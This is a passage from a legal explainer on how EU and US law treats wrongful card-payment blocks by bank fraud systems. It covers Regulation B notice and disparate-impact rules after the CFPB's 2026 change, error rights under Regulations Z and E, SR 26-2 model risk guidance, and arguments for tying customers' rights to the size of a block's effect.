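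Article 4a permits this testing but does not require it. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended that the permission have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, as reported by the National Law Review (2026).

### Notice in the United States

If an American tries to buy the headphones with a credit card and her bank blocks the payment, the bank doesn't have to tell her why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender to notify customers of an "adverse action" and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Refusing a loan or closing one customer's account counts as an adverse action, but refusing a payment at the point of sale generally does not. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives the example of a payment refused because the circumstances suggest fraud, such as heavy use of a card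 in a short time.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the exemption doesn't cover a refusal that amounts to a termination of the account. If the bank closed the account after the Montreal purchase, it would have to send her a notice, normally within 30 days. Suspending the card for an afternoon falls between refusing a purchase and closing the account, and probably needs no notice, but a suspension that lasts for months is harder to distinguish from a closure.

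A bank that is exempt from the notice rule is still bound by the ban on discrimination. As the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explains, ECOA forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction by race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status or age, among other grounds. This covers the use of an existing credit card. A bank that deliberately applied a lower threshold to Black customers would break the law each time it blocked a payment as a result. A debit card payment normally involves no credit, so ECOA doesn't apply to it, but an older civil rights law forbids intentional racial discrimination in any contract.

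### Disparate impact after July 2026

A bank is more likely to use a neutral system that has a higher false positive rate for one group, which American lawyers call disparate impact, than to set thresholds by race. Under the usual test, the customer first shows a disparity, and the bank then shows that its practice meets a genuine business need. The customer can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

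The CFPB has removed this theory from Regulation B. It proposed the change in November 2025 and published a largely unchanged final rule on 22 April 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency would no longer use disparate impact under ECOA.

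The legal argument is over ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics. The CFPB reads this phrase as covering the reason for an action, not its effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims about housing, relying partly on wording about effects that ECOA lacks. But Regulation B had recognised an effects test since the 1970s, and congressional reports from the time supported one. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer law organisation NCLC, argues that the new rule severely weakens the agency's fair lending enforcement.

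Customers can still sue under ECOA themselves, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous law, so the rule may carry less weight in court than in the CFPB's own work. State law may also allow claims that the CFPB won't bring.

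For now, a bank takes a greater legal risk by setting separate thresholds for men and women to equalise their false positive rates than by leaving the rates unequal. Separate thresholds deliberately treat customers differently by sex, which remains illegal for credit under ECOA. The bank can avoid that risk by looking for a better model, or for inputs that cause needless false positives.

Regulation B also limits what lenders can ask American credit customers about their race, religion and sex. It makes an exception for a "self-test", in which a lender checks whether it is complying with the law. The results can stay confidential in a lawsuit if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. This protects lenders that look for problems, but it also means the public rarely sees what they find.

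### Why a wrongful block is not an "error"

American customers have strong rights when their bank makes certain errors, under Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and most prepaid cards.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit or prepaid card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | A charge the customer didn't make, goods that never arrived, a miscalculation | A transfer she didn't authorise, a transfer of the wrong amount, a miscalculation |
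| Is a wrongful block an error? | No, since it puts no charge on her statement | Almost certainly not, since no transfer took place |
| Time limit for resolving an error | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | 10 business days, or usually 45 if the bank credits the money in the meantime |
| Customer's share of a thief's spending | At most $50 | $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days, and $500 or more if she waits too long |

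Because a wrongful block isn't an error, a complaint about one doesn't start any of these deadlines. A debit customer can also bring a claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which makes a bank liable for losses it causes by failing to make a transfer that the account terms required. Those terms usually let the bank refuse suspicious payments, so most claims would fail unless the bank had ignored its own rules.

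Most of the financial pressure on banks therefore comes from missed fraud. The bank or the shop has to bear most of that loss, whereas honest customers whose payments the system blocks can rarely claim anything. A bank may still worry about losing these customers, but the law in Europe and the United States gives it almost no further reason to avoid blocking them.

The CFPB acted against account freezes at Bank of America and Wells Fargo under a general ban on unfair practices, which applies only when the harm is substantial. Blocking one purchase of headphones would not meet that standard, but thousands of short blocks together might.

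### What bank supervisors ask for

The main American supervisory text on whether a bank's models work was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced it on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes three activities that are relevant to a fraud model.

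1. Validation evaluates whether the model performs as expected and where its limits are. It normally happens before first use. If the bank urgently needs a new model, for example during a fraud wave, it can start sooner but should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely.
2. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in reality. If the errors stay outside limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
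3. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

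All of this matches good practice for a card fraud system, but it leaves the hardest parts to the bank. Under the guidance, the method of outcomes analysis depends on the available data, so a bank could leave out blocked payments, which mostly lack labels, and never measure its false positive rate. The guidance also defines model risk by the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a fault that moves false positives from one group of customers to another, as in the simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw, might cost the bank almost nothing.

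SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This probably rules out many hand-written blocking rules, and the continent rule that stopped the headphones purchase could well be one of them. Generative AI is also out of scope, so the guidance has no specific advice for a bank that uses a language model to review its blocks. Under the guidance, banks should still decide on suitable controls for whatever it leaves out.

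Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which is mainly aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices. By contrast, Regulation B requires lenders to regularly revalidate any credit scoring system that uses age, and suggests checking whether recent applicants still resemble the ones used to validate it. A fraud score doesn't measure creditworthiness, so that requirement probably doesn't apply to it.

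### Reasons for the light treatment, and objections

Lawmakers have good reasons to treat fraud detection more lightly than lending. A shop can't wait a day for a decision on a payment, as a lender's customer can for a decision on an application. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a bank would also have to plan changes to its system in advance or repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, and thieves would benefit from any delay. Formal notices would be a burden, because a bank with a million payments a day would have to send nearly 2,700 letters a day, many about payments that a thief attempted.

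Speed is a reason not to require a person to approve a block beforehand, but it doesn't explain why an American customer has no right to be told the reason for it that evening. The bank has already logged the reason and could text it to her at almost no cost.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because an explanation can help a thief. A thief who learned that the bank had blocked him because of a purchase on another continent would know to wait an hour. But the bank can check who is asking before it explains anything, and it can give a general reason without revealing the threshold. The European rule on suspended cards sensibly includes an exception for security. Secrecy is also a poor argument against keeping logs or comparing false positive rates between groups, because a thief could do very little with either.

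Most of the blocks in the example stop honest customers without protecting them. This weakens another argument for leniency, which is that blocks protect cardholders.

Another objection is that several of these exemptions depend on a system's purpose and ignore the size of its effects. The AI Act treats a fraud detection model that delays a purchase by ten minutes the same as one that freezes someone's savings for a month. Tying the duties to the effect on the customer would make more sense. A block that she can undo herself within minutes needs little more than a text message and a log entry. If she loses access to her card or account for more than a day, the bank should have to give her a reason, a review by someone who can reverse the decision, and a deadline for that review.
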